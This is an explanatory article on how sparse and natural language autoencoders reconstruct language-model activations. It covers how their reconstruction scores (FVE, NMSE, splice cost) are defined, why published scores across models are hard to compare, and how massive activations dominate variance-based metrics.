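# Why Activation Autoencoders Reconstruct Some Language Models Better Than Others

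## What is an activation autoencoder, and how is its reconstruction scored?

An activation autoencoder is a neural network that converts a language model's internal state into a code that people can read, then rebuilds the state from that code alone. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, build these networks because the internal state is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) expresses the state as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), a design that the AI company Anthropic published in May 2026, expresses it as a passage of English. Comparing the rebuilt numbers with the originals shows how much information the code preserves. The same method preserves more for some language models than for others, partly because of the models and partly because of how researchers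 compute the score.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The model represents each token as a vector, called its embedding. In the simplest design, which *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) writes out, the model adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The resulting vector then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 small and 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. Each layer combines the current vector with information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the current vector. This addition is made through residual connections, which *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes as carrying information through the network by accumulating layer outputs. The running sum is called the residual stream.

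An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one point in the network, usually the residual stream after a chosen layer. Its length, the activation dimension d, is 768 in GPT-2 small and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B. The activation depends only on that token and the tokens before it.

How much of the earlier text an activation holds changes with depth. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a small model on artificial sentences generated from a known tree of hidden variables, then used linear regression to find which variables each activation encoded. The starting vectors held only the token itself. After the first layer, the activation at the second position held the hidden variable behind the first two tokens. After the second layer, the activation at the fourth position held the variable behind all four. A deep activation in a real language model may likewise hold a summary of a long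 stretch of text, which an autoencoder has to pass through a narrow code.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input into a code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into something close to the input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that copying would be trivial if the code were as large as the input, so designers restrict the code. Traditionally, they make it shorter than the input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead has a code much longer than the input, with nearly every entry zero. The code is long because, according to the superposition hypothesis, a language model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

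Training starts from a frozen language model, the subject model. Researchers run text through it and collect the activations x at one layer. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, the encoder is

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here b_pre is a learned offset, and W_enc is a matrix with one row for each of the n features in the dictionary. Multiplying a row by the centred activation gives one number, which is large when the activation points in the direction that the row picks out. A second offset, b_enc, shifts that number up or down, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder is

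x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The n columns of W_dec are the dictionary. Each column is a direction with as many entries as an activation. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its feature's value in z, plus the offset.

ReLU alone leaves too many features active, so an SAE needs a further rule. The oldest one adds a magnitude penalty to the training loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

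The first term is the squared error, the second is the sum of the feature values, and λ sets how strongly feature activity is penalized. Because the penalty depends on the size of the values as well as their number, features that belong in the code come out too small. A feature that should have the value 4 may come out at 3. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) lists this shrinkage among the standard failures of penalty-trained SAEs.

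TopK drops the penalty, so its loss is just the squared error. It keeps the k largest of the n numbers and sets the rest to zero. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes the SAE as selecting k vectors from n and using their weighted sum as the reconstruction. JumpReLU instead learns a threshold for each feature, leaving values above it unchanged and setting values below it to zero. TopK allows every token the same number of features, k, but under JumpReLU one token may use twenty and the next two hundred, so researchers report the average number per token, written L0.

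In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) train TopK dictionaries with n = 4d and k = 64. On GPT-2 small, that means 3,072 features, of which 64 are active on any one token. The largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, on GPT-4, has 16 million features.

A reconstruction score means little without the dictionary size n and the number of active features k. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the activation dimension d, because that many directions can rebuild almost any vector. They also note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reach perfect reconstruction with a single active feature by having an entry close to every possible activation, though nobody would learn anything from it.

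### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. Researchers can check a description by testing whether a second model, given only that description, can reproduce the activation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains to a general audience that they can't check the description directly because nobody knows what an activation truly encodes.

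Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build both halves of the autoencoder from the subject model. The verbaliser is a full copy. Its prompt is a request to describe a vector and contains one placeholder token. The rescaled activation replaces that token's embedding, and the verbaliser then generates the description one token at a time. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives the description inside a second fixed prompt, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

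Plain copies fail at this because the verbaliser has never received a mid-network activation in place of a word's embedding, so it produces nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut text snippets off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would need to keep track of at each cut. They then trained the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. One snippet recounts a purge at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off inside a title, at "Annals of the Jos". Claude wrote that the dynasty's name needs completing, that the register is formal chronicle, and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow. The warm start alone typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, by a measure defined below.

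After that, the two halves train together to reduce the average squared error between activation and reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because gradients cannot pass through its discrete word choices. It generates several descriptions of the same activation, each is given a reward equal to the negative of its reconstruction error, and training makes the higher-reward descriptions more likely. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeats this training on the open model Qwen3-8B, with groups of eight descriptions and 500 rounds of training.

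The reconstruction error does not measure whether the text is readable English. The warm start and a penalty on drifting from its style both help to keep the text legible. In early experiments without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs degenerate into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving.

The passage that serves as the code must be under 500 tokens. Since the training activations come from longer contexts, the verbaliser cannot succeed by copying out the whole context. It is hard to say whether this limit is tighter than 64 active features. An SAE gives each feature it uses an exact value, while a description has to convey strength in words, but English can combine ideas in ways that a fixed dictionary cannot.

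### The scores

Write x for an activation, x̂ for its reconstruction and x̄ for the mean of all the activations in the test set. The fraction of variance unexplained is

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

with both sums running over all the test tokens. The fraction of variance explained is FVE = 1 − FVU. The denominator is the error of a system that ignores its input and always returns the mean, so an FVE of 0 is no better than that constant guess and an FVE of 1 is perfect. Zero is not the bottom of the scale. As *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) points out for SAEs on an image-and-text model, FVU can exceed 1, and FVE is then negative.

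Normalised mean squared error divides by the activation's own squared length instead:

NMSE = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

Researchers usually compute this for each token and then average the results. The formula doesn't subtract the mean activation, so the implied baseline is a vector of zeros, which is much easier to beat than the mean when the activations are far from the origin.

Error metrics with similar names can use different formulas. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI report a "normalized" error, which they divide by the error of always predicting the mean, so it is an FVU. OpenAI's sample code for its autoencoders prints a quantity with nearly the same name, but divides the error by each activation's squared length.

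Splice cost measures something else, the effect on the subject model's predictions. Researchers run the subject model up to the chosen layer, swap in the reconstruction, let the remaining layers finish the computation, and record the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Then

splice cost = loss with reconstructions − loss with original activations

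A splice cost of 0.1, in natural logarithms, means that the probability of the correct token has fallen by about 10% on (geometric) average.

Some papers convert this into a percentage. The loss-recovered score in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, is (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀), where H* is the loss with reconstructions, H_orig the original loss, and H₀ the loss after replacing the activations with zeros. The zeros are again a weak baseline, because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the increase. For example, the 16-million-feature SAE from Gao and colleagues recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, yet GPT-4 with the SAE spliced in predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

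### One reconstruction, several scores

A small example shows how much the formulas' results can differ. Suppose a subject model has two-dimensional activations and the test set has three tokens. The autoencoder reconstructs one activation exactly and shrinks the other two by a quarter. The mean activation is (2,2).

| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared distance from mean | Squared length | NMSE |
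|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) | (3,0) | 1 | 8 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| (0,4) | (0,3) | 1 | 8 | 16 | 0.0625 |
| (2,2) | (2,2) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total (average for NMSE) | | 2 | 16 | 40 | 0.0417 |

FVE is 1 − 2/16 = 0.875. If we don't subtract the mean and instead divide the total error by the total squared length, the score is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95. Subtracting the average per-token NMSE from 1 gives about 0.958. The last two scores differ only in how they weight tokens. The perfectly reconstructed token has the shortest activation, so its weight is 8/40 in the pooled score but one third in the per-token average.

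The gap between the first score and the others can get arbitrarily close to 1. Adding (10,10) to every activation and every reconstruction changes neither the errors nor the variance, so FVE stays at 0.875. But the total squared length rises to 880, which raises the score without the mean to 0.998 even though the autoencoder has not improved.

NLA researchers also rescale activations before scoring reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to length 1 before they measure anything. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula, which rescales the reconstruction as well, so that only direction affects the score. In the example above, every reconstruction points in exactly the right direction, so this version of FVE is 1. The shrinkage that left an eighth of the variance unexplained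 no longer affects the score.

Direction-only FVE also depends on the subject model in a way that is easy to miss. If c is the average cosine between activation and reconstruction, and m is the length of the mean of the rescaled activations, then it follows from the formulas in Blasi Núñez and colleagues that

FVE = 1 − 2(1 − c) / (1 − m²)

An NLA with an average cosine of 0.9 has an FVE of 0.8 on a subject model whose activations point evenly in all directions (m = 0). If the subject model's activations share a common direction, with m² = 0.5, the same cosine gives an FVE of 0.6.

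The same method, with the same code limit and formula, can score higher on one subject model than on another. The difference could come from a few extremely large activation values that dominate the variance, the model's size and activation dimension, the choice of layer, the geometry of the activations, how the language model and the autoencoder were trained, or the input text.

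## How much do scores differ between models, and can published scores be compared?

Published FVE scores for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) run from about 0.5 to 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores between 0.6 and 0.8 for their NLAs for three Claude models. They also released NLAs for four open models on Hugging Face, through the account kitft. The reported score is 0.752 for Qwen 2.5 7B (kitft, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*) and 0.763 for Gemma 3 27B (*nla gemma3 27b L41 av*). For Llama 3.3 70B it is 0.80, according to a summary of the release by the hosting company Featherless (*Llama-3.3-70B-NLA-L53-av*). The fourth model, Gemma 3 12B, is listed without a score (kitft, *NLA Models*).

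Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more carefully in *SharedSAE*. They trained an SAE on each of four base models (models without chat training) with roughly a billion parameters each. The scores range from 0.807 to 0.868.

| Subject model | d | Layer | Method and code size | Evaluation text | Score definition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5 | unpublished | two thirds of the way up | NLA, under 500 tokens | mostly pretraining-like text | FVE, activations rescaled to length 1 | 0.6–0.8 |
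| Claude Opus 4.6 | unpublished | two thirds of the way up | NLA, under 500 tokens | mostly pretraining-like text | FVE, activations rescaled to length 1 | 0.6–0.8, below both Haikus |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,584 | 20 | NLA, 2–3 paragraphs | training set, half chat and half web text | FVE, rescaled activations | 0.752 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 41 | NLA, 2–3 paragraphs | training set, half chat and half web text | FVE, rescaled activations | 0.763 |
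| Llama 3.3 70B | 8,192 | 53 | NLA, 2–3 paragraphs | training set | FVE, rescaled activations | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3.2 (about 1B each) | about 1,000–2,000 | one per model | SAE, k = 128 | held-out text, the same for all four | FVE, original lengths | 0.868, 0.838, 0.812, 0.807 |

Among the three open NLAs, those for larger subject models score higher. The Claude NLAs show the opposite trend, assuming that Opus is larger than Haiku, since the two Haiku models have similar FVE curves and Opus 4.6's curve is below both throughout training.

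Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't offer a reason for the lower Opus scores, and they warn against treating the three curves as a controlled comparison across model scale. They used the same training data and relative depth for all three models. But they chose the hyperparameters and training budget separately for each, so the number of training steps and the computation per step both differ. FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so the stopping point alone affects the final score. The Opus NLA also did best on four of the five tests of whether its descriptions contain information the researchers knew in advance. Its lower FVE therefore doesn't show that it reads its subject model less well.

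### The same accuracy can produce different scores

Even with identical training, the same average cosine would give different FVEs on different subject models, as the formula for direction-only FVE in the previous section implies. That formula follows in two steps. When every activation and every reconstruction has length 1, the squared error for one token is

‖x − x̂‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x̂‖² − 2 x·x̂ = 2 − 2cos

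where cos is the cosine of the angle between the activation and its reconstruction. The total variance, averaged over tokens, is

average of ‖x − x̄‖² = average of ‖x‖² − ‖x̄‖² = 1 − m²

where m is the length of the mean activation x̄. Dividing the first by the second and subtracting from 1 gives FVE = 1 − 2(1 − c)/(1 − m²), with c as the average cosine.

The quantity m² is the average cosine between two activations picked at random, so it measures how alike the subject model's activations are. Suppose an NLA achieves an average cosine of 0.9. If m² is 0.1, its FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or 0.78. If m² is 0.7, its FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.3, or 0.33. The reconstructions are equally close to the originals in both cases, but the second score is lower because the activations are so alike that guessing their mean already works well.

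This applies to the published NLA scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale the activations and also subtract the mean in the denominator. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rescale to length √d instead of 1, which multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor and so doesn't change FVE. If the reconstruction kept its own length, an NLA could reduce its error slightly by making uncertain reconstructions shorter. The error is smallest when the length equals the cosine, where it is 1 − cos². At a cosine of 0.9 this is 0.19 instead of 0.20, too small a change to affect the argument.

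One independent NLA comes with enough information to calculate m². *Gemma-4-26B-A4B NLA*, by the developer ceselder, gives the variance of the rescaled activations as 0.6269, so m² is about 0.37. The NLA's best FVE on held-out text is about 0.55, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.86. The same cosine would give an FVE of 0.69 on a subject model with an m² of 0.1, but less than 0.1 on one with an m² of 0.7.

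Differences in m² could in principle produce the whole range of FVE scores that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report. An NLA with an average cosine of 0.92 has an FVE of 0.8 if m² is 0.2, and 0.6 if m² is 0.6. They describe FVE as a model-agnostic measure of training progress and plot their other tests against it. This is reasonable within one training run, because m² stays fixed while the NLA improves. But across subject models, the same FVE can correspond to quite different average cosines, and a lower FVE on Opus 4.6 could result from larger errors, more similar activations, or both. Publishing m² or the average cosine beside each FVE would distinguish these possibilities and take almost no extra work.

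The score also depends on which constant guess serves as the baseline. ceselder warns that a "mean-norm" baseline would raise the Gemma 4 score by about ten percentage points. This most likely means rescaling the mean activation to length 1 before using it as the guess. The error of that guess is 2 − 2m, which is 0.78 here, compared with 0.63 for the unscaled mean. Dividing the NLA's error by 0.78 instead of 0.63 raises an FVE of 0.55 to 0.64, close to the increase ceselder describes. Both versions compare the NLA with "the mean", so a reader could easily confuse them.

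### Other choices that prevent comparison

NLA scores ignore the length of an activation, while the SAE scores in the table include it. Results from Ognev and colleagues give some idea of how much this matters. One method they tested, SPARC, trains a dictionary shared between models and discards the length of each activation, so they had to restore a length before comparing its reconstructions with real activations. The directions of the reconstructions were the same in both comparisons, but SPARC's average FVE was 0.732 when they rescaled each reconstruction using the true activation and 0.643 when they used a single typical length for each model, which is all that would be available in practice.

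Tokens with longer activations also count more toward the score. FVE on unscaled activations adds up squared distances, so a token whose activation is ten times as far from the mean has a hundred times the weight. Rescaling activations to length 1 removes this effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rare activations in Gemma 3 27B that were much longer than the rest and produced a heavy tail of large errors. Without rescaling, the score on such a model depends on how well the autoencoder reconstructs a few tokens and on whether the researcher excludes them from the test.

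Two researchers can get different scores even if they use the same mean, lengths and tokens. The definition used here adds up the squared errors on all tokens and divides by the total variance. Some SAE evaluation code instead divides each token's squared error by that token's squared distance from the mean, then averages the ratios. Take two tokens with squared distances of 1 and 9 and squared errors of 0.5 and 0.9. The first method gives an FVE of 1 − 1.4/10, or 0.86. The second gives 1 − (0.5 + 0.1)/2, or 0.70. The second method gives much more weight to errors on tokens close to the mean, because it divides those errors by a smaller number.

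The variance in the denominator can come from text other than the test text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues calculate the mean and variance once, from the original model's activations on neutral prompts, and use them for every fine-tuned version of that model. This lets them compare versions of one model on a fixed scale, but it makes their FVE hard to compare with anyone else's. For example, if the test activations vary twice as much as those on the neutral prompts, an autoencoder that leaves 20% of the test variance unexplained gets an FVE of 0.6 instead of 0.8.

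The choice of text can also change the score by several points, even with the same formula. For the Gemma 4 NLA, ceselder reports an FVE of about 0.44 on the final training batches and between 0.51 and 0.55 on held-out prompts. The held-out score would normally be the lower one, but this held-out set contains only 20 prompts, which ceselder describes as easier than average, with noise of about five points either way. The scores for the released open NLAs come from their training sets. Half of that text is chat for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 27B, while the training text for the Claude NLAs is about 95% pretraining-like. Gemma 3 27B has two scores from the same research group, 0.71 at the end of the training run described in the paper and 0.763 on the release page. These two scores for the same subject model differ by 0.05, about as much as the scores of the Qwen and Llama NLAs differ from each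 other.

Code size differs too. Descriptions from the Claude NLAs can approach 500 tokens, while ceselder limits the Gemma 4 NLA to 150. The released open NLAs write two or three paragraphs where the Claude NLAs write four or five, according to *some observations about nla explanations*, notes by an outside user of the Gemma 3 12B NLA. The extra paragraphs may improve reconstruction less than their length suggests. When the same user edited a three-paragraph description, deleting the first two paragraphs raised reconstruction error only a little, while deleting the last, which describes the current token, raised it much more. The problem is more obvious for SAEs with different numbers of active features. An SAE with k = 128 passes on twice as many exact values as one with k = 64, so a higher score for the first is weak evidence that its subject model is easier to reconstruct.

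Differences in training can produce still larger gaps. *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by ceselder, describes a second NLA from the same developer, which reaches an FVE of about 0.78 after 800 steps of reinforcement learning. The Gemma 4 NLA levelled off at 0.51 to 0.55 over 500 steps. The two subject models have similar total parameter counts, but Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. The developer also used different training software for each NLA, and the Qwen NLA was already 20 points ahead before reinforcement learning began, at 0.53 against 0.33. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

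### Four models on the same text

Ognev and colleagues removed several of these problems for SAEs. They mainly wanted to find out whether one dictionary could serve several language models, which required activations from all four models on the same text.

Matching the text takes some work because the models' tokenizers divide it differently. One might split "reconstruction" into "recon" and "struction", and another into "re", "construct" and "ion". The researchers' program goes through the token sequences in parallel and extends whichever stretch of text is shortest until all four match. It then takes each model's activation at the last token of the matching stretch, when every model has processed the same text.

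In SharedSAE, each of the four subject models has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number has to represent the same thing in all of them. In half of the training steps, on average, the program uses all four models to select the active features. It rescales each model's feature values to a common overall size so that the model with the largest activations doesn't dominate, then adds up the values for each feature across the models and keeps the k largest totals. In the other steps, it uses one randomly chosen model to select the features for all four, so that the finished SAE also works when only one model is running.

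For comparison, Ognev and colleagues trained a dedicated SAE on each model and tested three earlier ways of sharing a dictionary. In USAE, one randomly chosen model encodes each batch and all the models decode it. SPARC adds the models' feature values without balancing them. A crosscoder learns a single sparse code for several sets of activations at once. The SharedSAE and SPARC scores below are for features selected using one model alone.

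| Measure | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVE, dedicated SAE | 0.868 | 0.838 | 0.812 | 0.807 |
| FVE, SharedSAE | 0.821 | 0.804 | 0.795 | 0.794 |
| FVE, USAE | 0.787 | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.743 |
| FVE, SPARC | 0.251 | 0.747 | 0.727 | 0.728 |
| FVE, crosscoder | 0.233 | 0.679 | 0.693 | 0.690 |
| Loss recovered, dedicated SAE | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.971 | 0.937 |
| Change in predictions (KL), dedicated SAE | 0.246 | 0.186 | 0.262 | 0.399 |

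SharedSAE has an average FVE of 0.803, against 0.831 for the dedicated SAEs, so sharing the dictionary keeps 96.6% of the explained variance. One might expect a larger loss if each model needed its own set of features. FVE falls by 0.047 for Gemma 3 but only 0.013 for Llama 3.2, which reduces the gap between them from 0.061 to 0.027.

Gemma 3 scores highest, followed by Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2, with dedicated SAEs, SharedSAE and USAE alike. The dedicated SAEs for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 differ by 0.061 in explained variance. They leave 13% and 19% of the variance unexplained, respectively, so the Llama 3.2 SAE leaves nearly 50% more unexplained.

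With SPARC and the crosscoder, Gemma 3 falls from first place to a distant last. Its dedicated SAE scored 0.868, so its activations can't be inherently hard to reconstruct. Ognev and colleagues found that Gemma 3 on its own selected from only about a quarter of SPARC's dictionary, while the other models used most of it. Testing the four models with SPARC alone would have made Gemma 3 look by far the hardest to reconstruct.

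Ognev and colleagues also used the SharedSAE code from one model to reconstruct the activations of another. The FVE was 0.78 to 0.79 when the target was Gemma 3, and 0.73 to 0.75 when it was Qwen3, OLMo 2 or Llama 3.2. Gemma 3 therefore keeps an advantage of about 0.04 even when the feature values come from another model's encoder, which suggests that its activations are easier to score well on. However, the test helps the decoder by rescaling the borrowed code to match the overall size of the target model's code. This would help more with Gemma 3 if its activation lengths vary more than those of the other models.

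The models rank differently when scored by how the reconstruction affects their predictions. The loss-recovered score here compares the reconstruction with replacing activations by their mean, a harder baseline than the zeros used in SAEBench. KL divergence measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the original activations, with zero meaning no change. Llama 3.2 is last on both measures, as it is on FVE, and its KL divergence is more than twice that of Qwen3. Gemma 3 has the highest FVE but comes third on loss recovered and second on KL divergence.

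The lower scores for Llama 3.2 are the best-supported difference between these subject models because they appear with the same text and the same k, for dedicated SAEs, SharedSAE and USAE, and on all three measures. However, the experiment doesn't match k relative to the activation dimension. The 128 active features equal 11% of the 1,152 dimensions in Gemma 3 1B and 6% of the 2,048 in Llama 3.2 1B, which may make the task easier for Gemma 3.

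No NLA comparison has been this well controlled. The two scores for Gemma 3 27B differ by 0.05, so a similar gap between subject models is weak evidence that they differ. The SAE evidence supports a difference of several hundredths between models of roughly the same size. Gemma 3's lead is harder to interpret than Llama 3.2's last place because Gemma 3 leads on variance explained but not on preserving predictions. This could happen if a few very large activation values accounted for much of Gemma 3's variance and were easy to reconstruct.

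## How do a few very large activations change the score?

In many language models, a few tokens in each text have activations far larger than the rest, with nearly all of the excess in a handful of dimensions. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) named these values "massive activations". Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) that the first token's activation typically grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers. A token a thousand times as far from the mean as the others counts a million times as much toward FVU. An SAE that reconstructs these few tokens well can therefore get a near-perfect score even if it reconstructs the other tokens poorly.

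### Where massive activations come from

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that massive activations in Llama and Qwen models appear abruptly, in one or two early feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block is the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In Llama 2 7B, the block responsible is in the second of 32 layers. The large values stay in the residual stream until blocks near the end of the network add similar values with the opposite sign. They are therefore present in the middle layers, where researchers often train autoencoders.

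These feed-forward blocks multiply two projections of their input together, so their output can grow with the square of the input. For the affected dimensions in Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues show that the output is approximately

output ≈ λ(s · h)²

where h is the token's activation after rescaling to a standard length, s is a fixed direction and λ is a very large number. Most tokens have almost nothing along s, so their output stays small. A token that lines up with s gets an enormous output. All the affected dimensions share nearly the same s, so they grow together and in nearly fixed proportions. As a result, the massive activations within a model all point in almost the same direction.

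Researchers still disagree about exactly how massive activations arise. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an explanation published earlier the same year holds for only a few models. It finds instead that a single dimension of the block's input controls massive activations, which appear once that dimension's value passes a threshold. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the jump in activation size to one layer, after which the first token's activation has almost the same direction whatever the text.

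Massive activations appear most reliably at the first token. When Sun and colleagues put each token in the vocabulary at the start of a text, more than 98% of them developed massive activations in each of the seven models tested. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so attention applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it toward s. Full stops and newlines can develop massive activations in a similar way because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers. *House of Cards* (2024) notes that the location depends on the model, which matters for attempts to avoid the problem by dropping the first token.

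Massive activations help produce attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention without carrying much content. For each token, an attention head (one of several parallel units in a layer) divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones. The weights must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to contribute. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the vector the first token passes on through attention is unusually short, so a head can put weight there with little effect on its output. The first token is also easy to distinguish, because the model rescales each activation before attention, and after rescaling a massive activation is nearly the same vector in every text.

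Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the link between massive activations and attention sinks in Llama 3 8B by removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token. The massive activation disappeared, and the share of heads using that token as a sink fell from 85–100% to zero. However, attention sinks still formed when Sun and colleagues trained models whose normalisation largely prevents massive activations, so these activations aren't the only way to make a sink.

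### Why one direction gets most of the variance

Suppose ordinary activations have a variance of 1 around their mean, and one token in a hundred has an activation 100 units from that mean, always at the same point. The distance between the two groups adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99 to the variance, all of it along the line that joins them. That line is therefore the first principal component (PC1), the direction of greatest variance, and it accounts for about 99% of the total.

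Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove a related result for activations without the mean subtracted. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let α be the average squared cosine between the first activation and the others, weighted by their squared lengths. The strongest direction then accounts for at least

(M + αR) / (M + R)

of the total squared length. To see why, consider the direction of the first activation. It captures all of M and, by the definition of α, a fraction α of R. The strongest direction can't capture less than this. When M is much larger than R, the bound is close to 1 even if the other tokens point elsewhere.

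Delisle and Tan measured the PC1 share, with the mean subtracted, after each layer of Pythia 160M. It is 10% after the first layer, 59% after the third and 93% after the fourth, and it stays above 87% until after the ninth. In randomly initialised copies of the model it never exceeds about 5%, so training produces the dominant direction.

### Splitting the score in two

Because reconstruction error can be split along PC1, the effect on FVU has an exact formula. Write v for the unit vector along PC1 and e = x − x̂ for the error on one token. The error has a component v·e along PC1 and a remainder e⊥ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras' theorem,

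‖e‖² = (v·e)² + ‖e⊥‖²

The distance from the mean, x − x̄, splits in the same way. Let V be the total variance summed over the test tokens, and let w₁ be the PC1 share, so that w₁V of the variance lies along PC1 and (1 − w₁)V lies outside it. Dividing the total squared error by V gives

FVU_total = Σ(v·e)²/V + Σ‖e⊥‖²/V

FVU_PC1 is the error along PC1 divided by the variance along PC1, or Σ(v·e)²/(w₁V). Content FVU does the same for everything else and equals Σ‖e⊥‖²/((1 − w₁)V). Substituting these into the line above gives

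FVU_total = w₁ FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) FVU_content

If the SAE reconstructs PC1 almost exactly, the first term vanishes and

FVU_content ≈ FVU_total / (1 − w₁)

For example, if PC1 has 99% of the variance and the SAE explains all of it but leaves a fifth of the remaining variance unexplained, the total FVU is only 0.002, which would be reported as 99.8% of variance explained.

The approximation is very accurate in practice. Delisle and Tan found that error along PC1 makes up less than 0.3% of total error in their SAEs.

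### Nine models, two rankings

Delisle and Tan trained their TopK SAEs (k = 64, n = 4d) on the middle-layer outputs of ten models. The models processed five million tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in passages of at most 128 tokens. The PC1 share ranged from 0.70 in Gemma 2 9B to 0.999 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For every model except Llama 3.1 70B, the table gives scores on 200,000 test tokens, averaged over three to five training runs.

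| Subject model | d | PC1 share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Rank by total FVU | Rank by content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,584 | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 3 | 7 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 4 | 6 |
| Pythia 160M | 768 | 93.1% | 0.0103 | 0.149 | 5 | 3 |
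| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 95.5% | 0.0128 | 0.284 | 6 | 8 |
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 81.9% | 0.0204 | 0.113 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 77.6% | 0.0467 | 0.208 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 9 | 5 |

Ranking the models by content variance explained instead of total variance explained moves Qwen 2.5 7B from first to last and Pythia 70M from seventh to first. Qwen's SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves 33% of the content variance unexplained, so the unexplained share is about 890 times larger for content variance than for total variance.

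Ranking the subject models by total FVU gives almost the same order as ranking them by PC1 share, with only Pythia 160M and Pythia 6.9B swapped. Total FVU therefore mostly measures how dominant PC1 is in each model. It also greatly exaggerates the differences between models: the highest total FVU is 180 times the lowest, while the highest content FVU is only three times the lowest.

Content FVU tends to rise with the activation dimension d, with a rank correlation of 0.86. It is between 0.11 and 0.15 for the three models with d below 1,000 and between 0.21 and 0.33 for the six with d above 2,000. But every SAE has 64 active features, so wider activations also get fewer active features per dimension, from one for every 8 dimensions in Pythia 70M to one for every 64 in Llama 3.1 8B. And d can't explain why Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, both with 3,584 dimensions, score 0.330 and 0.217.

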